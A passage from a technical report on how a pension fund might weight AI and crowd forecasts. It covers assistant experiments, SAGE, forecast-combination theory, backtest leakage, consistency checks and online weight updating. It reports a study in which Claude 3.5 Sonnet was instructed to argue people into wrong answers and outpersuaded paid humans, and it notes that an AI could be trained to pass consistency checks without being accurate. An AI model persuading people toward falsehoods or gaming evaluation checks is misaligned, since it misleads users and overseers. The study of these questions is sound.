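The answers were quantities, not probabilities, so the Brier score doesn't apply. The researchers took the distance between forecast and outcome, limited the influence of extreme errors, and divided by the control group's standard deviation on each question. Lower is better:

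| | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| The same, without the hash-rate question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error of the group's median | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| The same, without the hash-rate question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

People with the good assistant were 24% more accurate than the control group, and people with the bad one were 28% more accurate. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant (p = 0.391).

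The hash-rate question accounts for much of this odd result. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin and entered numbers that were far too small. The noisy group's median answer was five orders of magnitude higher, which was much closer to the truth. With this question excluded, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%, and the difference between them became significant (p = 0.024). The researchers chose to exclude it after seeing the data, but the choice is reasonable because the question largely tested whether people understood the unit.

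Even so, the bad assistant's users beat the control group. One likely reason is that the assistant was a capable model that could explain what a quantity was and roughly how large it tends to be. Its direct forecast for commercial flights was 46% too high, yet its users' average error on that question was only 0.03, against 0.39 for the control group, where some people had presumably guessed wildly. Forecasting the trade agreement requires less of this kind of help, because every answer lies between 0% and 100%. On the exchange rate, however, the bad assistant's users did worse than the control group (0.78 against 0.67).

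The experiment therefore doesn't show that bad advice is harmless. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that their assistants made people worse than they would have been alone, because no group worked unaided. They also don't report forecasts from before the advice, so nobody can calculate how much weight people gave it. On the migrants question, a mechanical blend that gave the bad assistant's direct forecast a weight of 0.2 would have added an error equal to 94% of the true number. The people who used that assistant had about the same error as the control group (0.68 against 0.71). Either they discounted an implausible figure, or the control group's guesses were just as bad.

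The group medians are more worrying for anyone who relies on a crowd. Excluding the hash-rate question, the bad assistant made individuals more accurate on average but nearly doubled the error of the group's median, from 0.15 to 0.28. This can happen when an assistant makes individual errors smaller but pushes them in the same direction. Suppose the true number is 100 and five people guess 20, 70, 95, 160 and 400. Their average error is 95, but the error of their median is only 5. If an assistant leads them to guess 120, 125, 130, 135 and 140, their average error falls to 30, but the median's error rises to 30.

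It is not entirely clear what these medians measure. The paper introduces them as the accuracy of the group's median forecast, but its description of the calculation also fits the median of the individual errors. If they are medians of individual errors, the bad assistant helped people who would otherwise have been very wrong but made the typical person less accurate. With all six questions included, the noisy group had the best median of the three, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about crowds.

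They also expected weaker forecasters to gain more from the assistants, but found no sign that they did (p = 0.951 and 0.985). Their test of skill was crude, since it relied on three yes-or-no questions and on guesses about other people's answers. The margin of error is also wide enough to allow a difference of about 0.12 between stronger and weaker forecasters, roughly half the average gain. They found no clear effect of difficulty either. When they excluded the hash-rate question, the bad assistant helped significantly less on "hard" questions, but that category then contained only the question about migrants.

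### Stronger models and wrong advice

More recent models are better forecasters, but people don't necessarily make good use of them. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, the pilot study in which small teams forecast Polymarket contracts, used questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged a Brier score of 0.055 by themselves, and people without AI averaged 0.147. People who had a model fell into three groups:

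| How they used the model | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted its answer with little added reasoning | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |

People who used the model to check a prior guess did worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have. According to the study, they used the model to reinforce their reasoning rather than to challenge it. People who adopted the model's answer scored worse than the weakest model did alone (0.071), so they can't simply have copied the models' independent forecasts.

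The 42 people with a model averaged 0.136, only slightly better than people without one. The blend identity implies that an equal average of the unaided human forecasts and the models' forecasts would have scored 0.101 or better on the same questions. Combining the forecasts by formula would probably have made better use of these models than most of the people did.

The groups are small, though, and the study sorted users into them afterwards, so the nine best users may have been better forecasters to begin with. One participant's reported Brier score is negative, which is impossible and suggests errors in the data. The study also describes the best group as matching or exceeding the market, but the market's score of 0.035 was slightly better.

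A hedge has to work when the AI is wrong, so it matters how people respond to confident wrong advice. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a quiz that mixed trivia, illusions and forecasting questions. People earned money for correct answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into one of two answers. When it argued for the wrong answer, they chose that answer 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a paid human argued for it. These figures combine all three kinds of question, and they overstate the persuasion because some people would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. The model's influence declined as the quiz went on.

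Whether people learn to resist an unreliable model seems to depend on feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five science, logic and probability questions with a language model. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured whether it could change people's minds on the fifth. When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not distinguish the reliable model from the unreliable one.

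An analyst forecasting ten years ahead gets no feedback for ten years. Jones and colleagues make the same point about financial and career advice, where outcomes can come too late to learn from. Even when participants did get feedback, it did not stop many of them from following an unreliable model when they were unsure. In the experiment that ended with a question they had little confidence about, the model persuaded 61% of them after being wrong four times in a row.

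People got these puzzles right only about half the time, and the researchers had instructed the model to persuade. An ordinary AI forecaster isn't told to do that, but language models still attach fluent explanations to their advice, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that these explanations make the advice seem more credible.

### Combinations and the better partner

Evidence from outside forecasting covers far more experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. These figures are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation of performance.

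The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were the better of the two, but it did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In one experiment, an AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help, which was less accurate than the AI alone. The second case becomes more relevant to forecasting as AI systems catch up with top forecasters on short-term questions.

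For a hedge, it is fairer to compare the combinations with the fund's default of using humans alone, and by that standard they did well even when the AI was less accurate than the humans. But most of the experiments involved choosing among set options, often with cues that let a knowledgeable person, such as an experienced birdwatcher, spot the AI's mistakes, and a ten-year forecast may have no such cues.

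Newer evidence is also less encouraging about weak assistants. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. They beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the details may change. Neither meta-analysis is specifically about forecasting. A review of that field, *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, lists trust calibration among the field's significant gaps.

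### Fixed weights and chosen weights

A person's choice of weights can make a hedge better or worse than the formula. Write wᵢ for the weight on question i and Δᵢ for the AI's extra squared error on that question. The blend identity holds on each question separately, and averaging it over all of them gives

**final Brier score = initial Brier score + w̄Δ + Cov(wᵢ, Δᵢ) − average of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)(aᵢ − hᵢ)²**

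where w̄ is the average weight. The covariance is the new term. It improves the score if the person leans on the AI where the AI is more accurate, and worsens it if the person leans on the AI where it is less accurate.

Suppose the AI's squared error is 0.30 worse than the analyst's on half the questions and 0.20 better on the other half. Compared with using the analyst's forecasts alone, and before the discount for averaging, giving the AI a fixed weight of 0.2 raises the average squared error by 0.01. If the analyst recognises the bad half and gives the AI no weight there and a weight of 0.4 on the good half, the error falls by 0.04. If the analyst finds the AI more convincing on the bad half and reverses those weights, the error rises by 0.06. The AI's average weight is 0.2 in all three cases.

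A person helps most when the AI makes an obvious blunder. If the AI's 5% rests on confusing the trade agreement with one that has already lapsed, the analyst can ignore it, while the formula would still move the forecast to 65%. The analyst can do the most harm by accepting an error that is fluently argued. If the analyst adopts the 5% and the agreement survives, the Brier score worsens by more than ten times as much as it would with a fixed weight of 0.2. The ceiling on the log score also disappears, because the analyst can follow the AI all the way to 0%.

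The fund can keep both the analyst's judgement and the protection of a fixed-weight blend by recording the analyst's forecast twice, as Liu and Sinchaisri did. The analyst enters a probability and the reasons for it before seeing the AI's forecast, then enters a final probability and says what changed. The fund stores both entries and the AI's forecast, and uses the analyst's initial probability in the blend.

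Recording each analyst's forecast before and after they see the AI's shows the weight of advice on the same day. The fund can see which analysts nearly always adopt the AI's answer and which never move, and can look closely at questions where the gap was large. Once questions resolve, it can compare the final forecasts with the fixed-weight blend to learn whether the analysts' choices improved accuracy. Committing to a number first may make people cling to it, since people in many advice experiments moved only part of the way towards their adviser. That reluctance doesn't affect the fixed-weight blend.

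Until then, the fund can cap the weight of advice. If the final forecast always lies between the analyst's initial number and a blend with an AI weight of c, the log-score loss has the same ceiling as with a fixed weight of c. With a cap of 0.4, the analyst could choose any forecast from 50% to 80% on the trade agreement, and could still ignore an AI forecast they thought was a blunder. The loss could not exceed 0.51.

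A cap can also block a justified change. If the AI finds that a government has given formal notice of withdrawal, the analyst should probably go well below 50%. The fund could allow a change beyond the cap once a colleague has checked the notice itself, because the forecast would then depend on the document rather than on the AI's reliability.

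## Choosing the AI's weight before any question has resolved

Suppose the pension fund has collected AI and crowd forecasts separately on 40 long-range questions, and the two typically differ by 20 percentage points. The fund then knows on the first day that the disagreement D is 0.04, but it won't know the skill gap Δ for years. During this cold start, the fund must set a weight with few or no questions resolved.

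The fund can still set one from its beliefs about Δ. In the blend identity Δ appears only once, multiplied by w, so the expected change in the Brier score from blending is

wE[Δ] − w(1 − w)D

where E[Δ] is the average of the possible gaps, each counted in proportion to its probability. The best starting weight is therefore

**w = ½(1 − E[Δ]/D)**

with the same floor of 0 and ceiling of 1 as before. If the fund thinks the AI is equally likely to match the crowd (Δ = 0) or to be clearly worse (Δ = 0.05), then E[Δ] is 0.025 and the starting weight is 0.19. Negative numbers mean that the blend beats the crowd:

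| AI weight | Change in Brier score if Δ = 0 | Change if Δ = 0.05 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | −0.003 | +0.001 | −0.0009 |
| 0.13 | −0.005 | +0.002 | −0.0013 |
| 0.19 | −0.006 | +0.003 | −0.0014 |
| 0.50 | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.0025 |

A fund that was certain Δ was 0.025 would also choose 0.19. Under the Brier score, expecting the AI to be worse is a reason to lower its weight, but being unsure how good it is isn't. Averaging the best weights for the two cases, 0.5 and 0, gives 0.25, which is too high because the floor at zero leaves out some of the harm the AI would do in the bad case.

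For a fixed E[Δ], a larger D means a larger AI weight, so wild forecasts can increase the AI's influence. Suppose D had been 0.12 instead of 0.04. If the fund left E[Δ] at 0.025, the weight would rise to 0.40. But if all the extra disagreement were noise, it would also add 0.08 to the AI's expected error, and the right weight would fall to 0.06. The fund should therefore estimate Δ after it has seen D.

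It may be easier to choose the weight directly. If the AI's forecasts on some questions are 10 points above the crowd's, and the fund expects those events to happen about 2 points more often than the crowd forecasts, the AI's weight should be 0.2. The experiments that averaged AI and human forecasts provide a rough starting point, since the best AI weights over their full question sets ranged from about zero to a third.

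### Capping the loss

A fund may care more about avoiding a visible failure than about the expected score. It can then pick the largest loss it would accept in the bad case and solve for w:

wΔ − w(1 − w)D = largest acceptable loss

With Δ = 0.05 and D = 0.04, a limit of 0.002 lowers the weight from 0.19 to 0.13, and a limit of 0.001 lowers it to 0.08. The 0.002 limit cuts the loss in the bad case by about 40% but the expected gain by only about a tenth.

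The cap limits the loss as intended only if the fund assumed a bad enough case. If Δ turned out to be 0.10, a weight of 0.13 would worsen the Brier score by 0.008. Whatever Δ is, blending can't worsen the crowd's own Brier score, H, by more than 2w√(HD) + w²D. With H = 0.15 and w = 0.13, that limit is 0.02. To guarantee a loss below 0.002 whatever the AI forecasts, the fund would have to set w at about 0.013, which is hardly worth the trouble. But the worst case requires an AI whose forecasts always differ from the crowd's in the wrong direction, by an amount proportional to the crowd's error. An AI could hardly do that without access to the answers, so a cap based on a plausible bad case seems more sensible.

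### SAGE and the machine that counted as eight people

The best-documented attempt to set such weights in a competition predates modern language models. In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the final trial of its Hybrid Forecasting Competition to see whether machine forecasts could improve on crowds alone. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe their entry, SAGE, in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*. The trial ran from April to November and covered 398 questions on subjects such as oil prices, flu cases, elections and battle deaths. Of the 1,085 participants, 547 used SAGE and 538 formed a control group on a separate platform without machine forecasts.

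The machines were statistical models, most of which extrapolated from a series of past values. About 45% of the questions had an obvious data series behind them. The rules allowed no manual tuning, and new data sources sometimes arrived a couple of hours before a question opened.

Benjamin and colleagues describe a "cold-start problem" that affected two decisions. They had to choose among 28 candidate models while few questions had resolved, and performance varied so much between questions that early results were a poor guide. They also had to decide how much weight to give machines and people without knowing which were better, and they faced the same uncertainty with each new type of question.

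SAGE at first gave the machine forecast a fixed fraction of the crowd's weight, for instance a quarter, which makes w = 0.2. The version that scored best instead counted a machine forecast as eight people of average skill on questions with a data series, and as four on other questions, where the models were cruder. Ignoring SAGE's adjustments for skill and recency, a machine forecast that counts as eight people gets half the weight beside 8 human forecasters, a fifth beside 32 and about 7% beside 100.

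This is a clever rule for an AI with no track record, because crowd size is one of the few predictors of a crowd's accuracy known in advance. A forecast from three people is much noisier than one from thirty, so the AI should get more weight beside the smaller crowd. The rule makes less sense for very large crowds. Forecasters share errors, so a crowd of 400 is probably not much more accurate than one of 100, yet the rule would cut the AI's weight from 7% to 2%.

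SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best method in the control group. These are Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, which adds up the squared errors over all the possible answers and so doubles the usual score on a yes-or-no question. The improvement is about 10%, but very little of it came from adding machine forecasts to the average. Benjamin and colleagues reran the scoring with parts of the system removed:

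| Version | Share of the 0.033 gain |
|---|---|
| SAGE's way of combining people, applied to the control group alone | 31% |
| The same, applied to both groups of people together | 97% |
| The same, with machine forecasts added to the average | 100% |

The last step gained about 0.001. The step from 31% to 97% is hard to interpret because it doubled the number of people and brought in some who had seen machine forecasts, so the average already included some of the machines' information. On the questions that SAGE's strongest model covered, adding its forecast to the average improved the score by 2 to 3 percentage points, and letting people see model forecasts improved their combined forecast by 6%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

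The machine's low weight may also help explain the small gain. A machine that counts as eight people can't move the average far when thousands of human forecasts come in every month. When Benjamin and colleagues randomly deleted human forecasts to simulate a system with few forecasters, the machine forecasts did much more to keep the score from getting worse.

SAGE also tested what to show people, by assigning its users at random to three displays. In the table, each question's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and lower is better:

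| What users saw | Average score | Score at the 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| News and historical charts | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| The same, plus a model's forecast | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| The same, plus controls for adjusting the model | 0.002 | −0.508 |
| Control group, with none of these | −0.021 | −0.486 |

Charts and model forecasts existed for only 177 of the questions, which dilutes any effect. Seeing the model's forecast helped the better forecasters but did little for the average one. Forecasters rarely used the controls. The control group's average beat the averages of all three display groups, but the control group worked on a different platform, so the comparison among SAGE's own users is cleaner.

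The models were nearly as accurate as the best combination of human forecasts, and the two did well on different questions (their scores had a correlation of 0.3). So the models probably deserved more weight than a team could have justified in April. Even at the end, Benjamin and colleagues found no simple feature of a question that predicted whether the model or the crowd would do better on it. A fund that varies the AI's weight by topic from the first day will therefore probably guess badly.

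### Bates and Granger, and the case for equal weights

Statisticians have worked on the same choice since 1969, when Bates and Granger published a way to weight two forecasts by the size of their past errors. If both forecasts are unbiased, the weight that minimises the variance of the combined error is

w = (H − C) ÷ (H + A − 2C)

where H and A are the average squared errors of the humans and the AI, and C is the average product of their errors. The denominator is D, and the whole expression equals ½(1 − Δ/D), so this is the blend identity's best weight in other symbols. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, give the general version for any number of forecasts, and note that in practice one has to estimate the quantities in it.

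Bates and Granger also suggested leaving out C, which is hard to estimate, and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its squared error. For two forecasters that gives w = H ÷ (H + A). On yes-or-no questions, this shortcut can give a weight far from the best one. Suppose the crowd scores 0.15 and the AI 0.175, with D at 0.04. The best AI weight is 0.19, but the shortcut gives 0.46, and the blend then does slightly worse than the crowd alone. The weight is too high because the shortcut leaves out the correlation between the two forecasters' errors, which is 0.88 here.

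The formula needs past errors, and none exist before the first question resolves. The procedure in Bates and Granger's paper starts with a weight of 0.5, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), and then shifts weight towards the forecast with the lower squared error. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) offers a justification for starting with equal weights. It treats equal expected accuracy as arguably a plausible default when nobody knows who is better, and for two forecasters that assumption makes equal weights optimal. The assumption corresponds to E[Δ] = 0 in the starting-weight formula.

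Equal weights have also done surprisingly well long after forecast errors became available. In 2004, Stock and Watson gave the name "forecast combination puzzle" to the repeated finding that simple combinations outperform sophisticated adaptive ones, as quoted in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). Wang and colleagues report, for example, that an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data in the M4 forecasting competition.

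Estimation error explains much of the puzzle. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, traced the poor performance of accuracy-based weights partly to their instability, even with only two forecasts. The cost is easy to calculate. Since a wrong weight costs D times the square of the miss, a noisy estimate costs on average D times its variance. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the equivalent term for forecasts in general. If the fund fits its weight by regression to n resolved questions, the variance is roughly H/(nD). D cancels, and the expected cost of estimating the weight is about

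**H ÷ n**

With H = 0.15 and 30 resolved questions, that is 0.005, more than three times the 0.0014 that the blend could gain with a perfect weight of 0.19. An equal average would cost 0.0039 relative to the perfect weight, so it would beat the fitted weight until about 38 questions had resolved. A starting guess that missed the best weight by 0.1 would cost only 0.0004, and would beat the fitted weight until about 375 questions had resolved. (Keeping fitted weights between 0 and 1 reduces their cost, so these thresholds are somewhat too high.)

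In this example, the equal average and the weight fitted to 30 questions both do worse than the crowd alone. The puzzle is a good argument for fixing a weight in advance, but a weaker one for fixing it at 0.5. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises Smith and Wallis's explanation, which applies when the best weights are close to equal. That may well be true of two economic models that have both stayed in use for years, but the best weights for an untested AI and the crowd may be far from equal.

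Not all the evidence favors equal weights. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the simple average. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the usual statistical tests can hardly distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because variation in the underlying forecasts obscures the difference. Equal weights may therefore seem hard to beat partly because the tests miss small gains from estimated weights.

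For the fund, giving the AI a weight of 0.5 is defensible if it is one of the best current systems and the crowd is small or has no track record. If the crowd is strong or the AI is ordinary, the experiments so far suggest a lower weight.

### Short-term results

The starting weight now depends on E[Δ]. In the fund's example, lowering the probability of the bad case from one half to one quarter raises the starting weight from 0.19 to 0.34, while raising that probability to three quarters lowers the weight to 0.03. It would therefore help to know what evidence could justify changing the probability without a ten-year wait.

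The most obvious basis for the AI's weight is its record on short questions, where the best systems of 2026 are close to the best humans. Some faults visible in that record should carry over to long questions, such as misreading the question or giving 1% to things that often happen. But the gap in skill between the AI and humans can change with the time left until resolution. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with market prices at different lead times. Several leading models beat the market when they forecast far in advance, but the market overtook them as resolution approached and news arrived. If that pattern continued, short-term results would understate the AI's value on long questions.

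*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) suggests the opposite. In that study, a language model combined the forecasts of experts surveyed by the European Central Bank. The combined forecasts were more accurate than a simple average one year ahead, but the advantage was smaller at two years and often not statistically significant. The paper attributes this to the experts' two-year forecasts, which were poor and gave the model little useful information. An AI that does its own research might not have this problem. Neither study tests horizons close to ten years, and together they don't establish whether Δ rises or falls with the horizon.

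One direct test of whether short-run accuracy helps settle long-run disagreements comes from human forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity over horizons up to 2100. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by then. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and how likely they thought the long-run catastrophes were, so accuracy couldn't be used to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to prefer.

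This doesn't prove that short-run skill fails to carry over, because nobody knows yet who was right about 2100. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament also had similar accuracy, which left little variation in skill to correlate with anything. But the fund is in the same position if its AI and its crowd are about equally good at quarterly questions and their forecasts on the trade agreement are far apart.

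A neutral assumption is that the gap Δ is the same on long-term questions as on short-term ones. Extra uncertainty about Δ in both directions does not change the starting weight, so the fund should lower the weight only if it has a reason to think the AI's accuracy falls faster than people's as the forecast horizon grows. The fund can still tighten the cap on losses, since a wider range of possible gaps includes worse ones.

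### Backtests and memory

The fund could score ten-year forecasts immediately by running a backtest, in which the AI forecasts as if from 2016 on questions whose answers are now known. But the model's training data cover the intervening decade, so it may already know the answers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes that instructions to ignore later events fail, because models can't reliably identify which parts of their knowledge come from after the cutoff.

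*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that the usual test for this kind of leakage doesn't work. The test compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training data end, and treats much better scores on the earlier ones as a sign that the model probably memorised the answers. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training ended, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. The models legitimately have more information about the period just before their training ended, and that information goes stale. Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of backtest data can separate memorisation from legitimate knowledge without an outside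 reference, such as a comparable model whose training data can't have included the answers.

Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort an AI's score. In one model of leakage, partial recall moves the forecast some fraction of the way from the value the AI would have given without recall towards the outcome. Suppose an AI without recall would have given 40% to something that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If recall moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, the AI gives 70% and scores 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would produce.

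To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes, which were removed from the second's. The first copy's Brier score was better by about 0.01 on questions where it had seen one such document, and by 0.063 where it had seen 64. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, so leakage inflates an AI's score most on the questions it would otherwise have forecast worst.

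Leakage distorts the blending weight more than it distorts the score. Take again an AI that scores 0.175 without leakage against the crowd's 0.15, with D at 0.04 and a best weight of 0.19. If the AI's memory of the outcomes moves each forecast a tenth of the way towards the outcome, its backtest score becomes 0.142 and its apparent best weight rises to 0.62, because the leaked answers look like corrections of the crowd. On new questions, a blend with that weight would score 0.006 worse than the crowd alone.

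Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among current models. GPT-5.5's advantage over archived live forecasts from related models dropped by 0.078 at the date its training ended (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), though only 60 of the questions fell before that date. They found no significant leakage in the other leading forecasting models they tested, but those tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more. A leak half that size would hide the whole expected skill gap in the fund's example.

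The answer to a long-range question can also be inferred from the fact that it has already resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If that question appears in a set of resolved questions from 2024, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be known until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for the same reason.

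Restricting a shorter backtest to questions that resolved after the model's training ended mostly prevents the model from remembering the answers. That restriction is impractical for a ten-year backtest, because a model trained only on data up to 2016 would be far too weak to stand in for the fund's AI. A good score on a ten-year backtest should therefore hardly change E[Δ], because it may reflect memory. A bad score is more informative, because memory usually helps, and an AI that loses to the crowd even with it will probably lose by more without it.

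### Consistency checks

The fund can also test whether the AI's forecasts are consistent with each other before any outcome is known. Suppose the AI gives the trade agreement a 5% chance of surviving ten years. Asked separately, it puts the chance of a change of government in that period at 60%, the chance that the agreement survives such a change at 20%, and the chance that it survives otherwise at 30%. Those last three answers imply a 24% chance of survival (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30%), so at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

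Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measurement by writing ten rules that any coherent set of probabilities must obey and scoring each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. They tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions that resolved in mid-2024, and compared these scores with the models' Brier scores.

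| Rule | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation, questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency with the rule about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well, but consistency with the simplest rule did not predict it on one of the two sets. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a college-level general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined consistency score adds only a little to knowing which model is generally stronger.

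An AI can also pass these consistency checks without forecasting well. Answering 50% to every question satisfies several of the rules. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts satisfied the targeted rules better but did not reliably become more accurate. A developer who trains an AI to pass the checks could therefore make them worthless as evidence of its accuracy.

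Failing a consistency check is more informative than passing one. If the AI gives 5% and 24% for the same event, the Brier score of their average, 14.5%, will be (0.19)² ÷ 4 = 0.009 lower than the average of their two Brier scores, whatever happens. The fund can get that improvement by asking both ways and using the average. But the inconsistency sets only a minimum on the AI's error, because an AI whose forecasts about trade policy were consistent but completely wrong would pass every check.

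Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so evidence on longer horizons is coming. Until then, the evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from questions that resolved within months. The fund also needs to compare the AI with the crowd, so it should put the same related questions to both. If only the crowd's answers are consistent with one another, the fund has a reason to raise the probability of the bad case. Raising it from 50% to 60% would cut the AI's starting weight from 0.19 to about 0.13.

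## Changing the weights as questions resolve

The starting weight is a guess about how good the AI is, and every resolved question gives the fund some evidence to correct it. The simplest rule is to multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the actual outcome, then rescale the weights so they sum to 1.

Suppose the humans start with a weight of 0.8 and the AI with 0.2. On the first question the humans say 70%, the AI says 90%, and the event happens. The humans' weight becomes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the AI's becomes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. These sum to 0.74, so after rescaling the AI has 0.18 ÷ 0.74 = 0.24. Two more questions follow:

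| Question | Humans | AI | Blend | Did it happen? | AI weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 74% | Yes | 0.24 |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 33% | No | 0.33 |
| 3 | 30% | 5% | 22% | Yes | 0.07 |

The AI gave the actual outcome 1.29 times the humans' probability on the first question and 1.5 times on the second, but only a sixth of their probability on the third. That one confident miss left the AI with much less weight than it started with. It would need about seven more forecasts as good as its first to make up for the miss.

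This is Bayes' rule applied to two hypotheses, one that the humans' probabilities are correct and the other that the AI's are. The starting weights are the hypotheses' prior probabilities, and the updated weights are their posterior probabilities.

The same rule is a case of exponential weighting, which multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where the learning rate η controls how fast the weights change. If the loss is the log score and η is 1, this factor is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) credits the general method, often called Hedge, to Vovk in 1990 and Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994.

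The Bayesian interpretation is hard to take literally because the humans and the AI are probably both somewhat wrong, but the rule has a guarantee that holds even then.

### A limit on the total loss

With a fixed AI weight of 0.2, the blend's log score can be worse than the humans' by up to 0.223 on each question. Updating that weight as questions resolve limits the total shortfall to 0.223 over any number of questions.

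To see why, let P be the product of the probabilities that the humans gave to the outcomes so far, and let Q be the same product for the AI. Without rescaling, the two weights are now 0.8P and 0.2Q. The probability that the blend gives to the next outcome is the sum of these weights after that question divided by their sum before it. When we multiply the blend's probabilities over all the questions, each sum cancels with the next one, and only the last remains:

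product of the blend's probabilities = 0.8P + 0.2Q

This is at least 0.8P and at least 0.2Q. Taking minus the logarithm gives two limits:

**blend's total log score ≤ humans' total + ln(1/0.8) = humans' total + 0.223**

**blend's total log score ≤ AI's total + ln(1/0.2) = AI's total + 1.61**

In the three-question example, the humans' total is 2.07, the AI's is 3.21 and the blend's is 2.22. The blend is 0.15 worse than the humans and 0.99 better than the AI.

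A blend with a fixed weight can do worse than the humans alone on every question. Suppose the fund faces 100 questions like the trade agreement, with the humans at 80% and the AI at 5%, and the event happens each time. A fixed weight of 0.2 on the AI adds 0.208 to the loss on each question, or 20.8 in total. With updating, the AI's weight falls to 0.015 after the first question, and the total added loss stays below 0.224.

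Updating doesn't always beat a fixed weight, though. On the three questions in the table, a fixed weight of 0.2 would have finished only 0.03 behind the humans. Updating did worse because it raised the AI's weight just before the AI's worst forecast.

The limit also applies only to the running total. If the AI has earned a weight of 0.9, a confident miss can make the blend score 2.3 worse than the humans on the next question. The blend can lose that much only because it has built up a lead on earlier questions, but that lead helps little if the next question is the one that matters. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* describes the same cumulative comparison, with a trusted base model in place of the humans, as "the only protection the theory gives". A fund with a few very important questions should therefore cap the AI's weight. A cap of 0.5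 limits the loss on any one question to 0.69.

### The version for Brier scores

A fund that judges its forecasts by Brier score can use a version of the rule designed for that score. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007) worked out the best form of Vovk's aggregating algorithm for it in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*. On yes-or-no questions their scores, like SAGE's, are twice the Brier scores used here, so their best learning rate of 1 becomes 2 and their limits on the total loss are halved.

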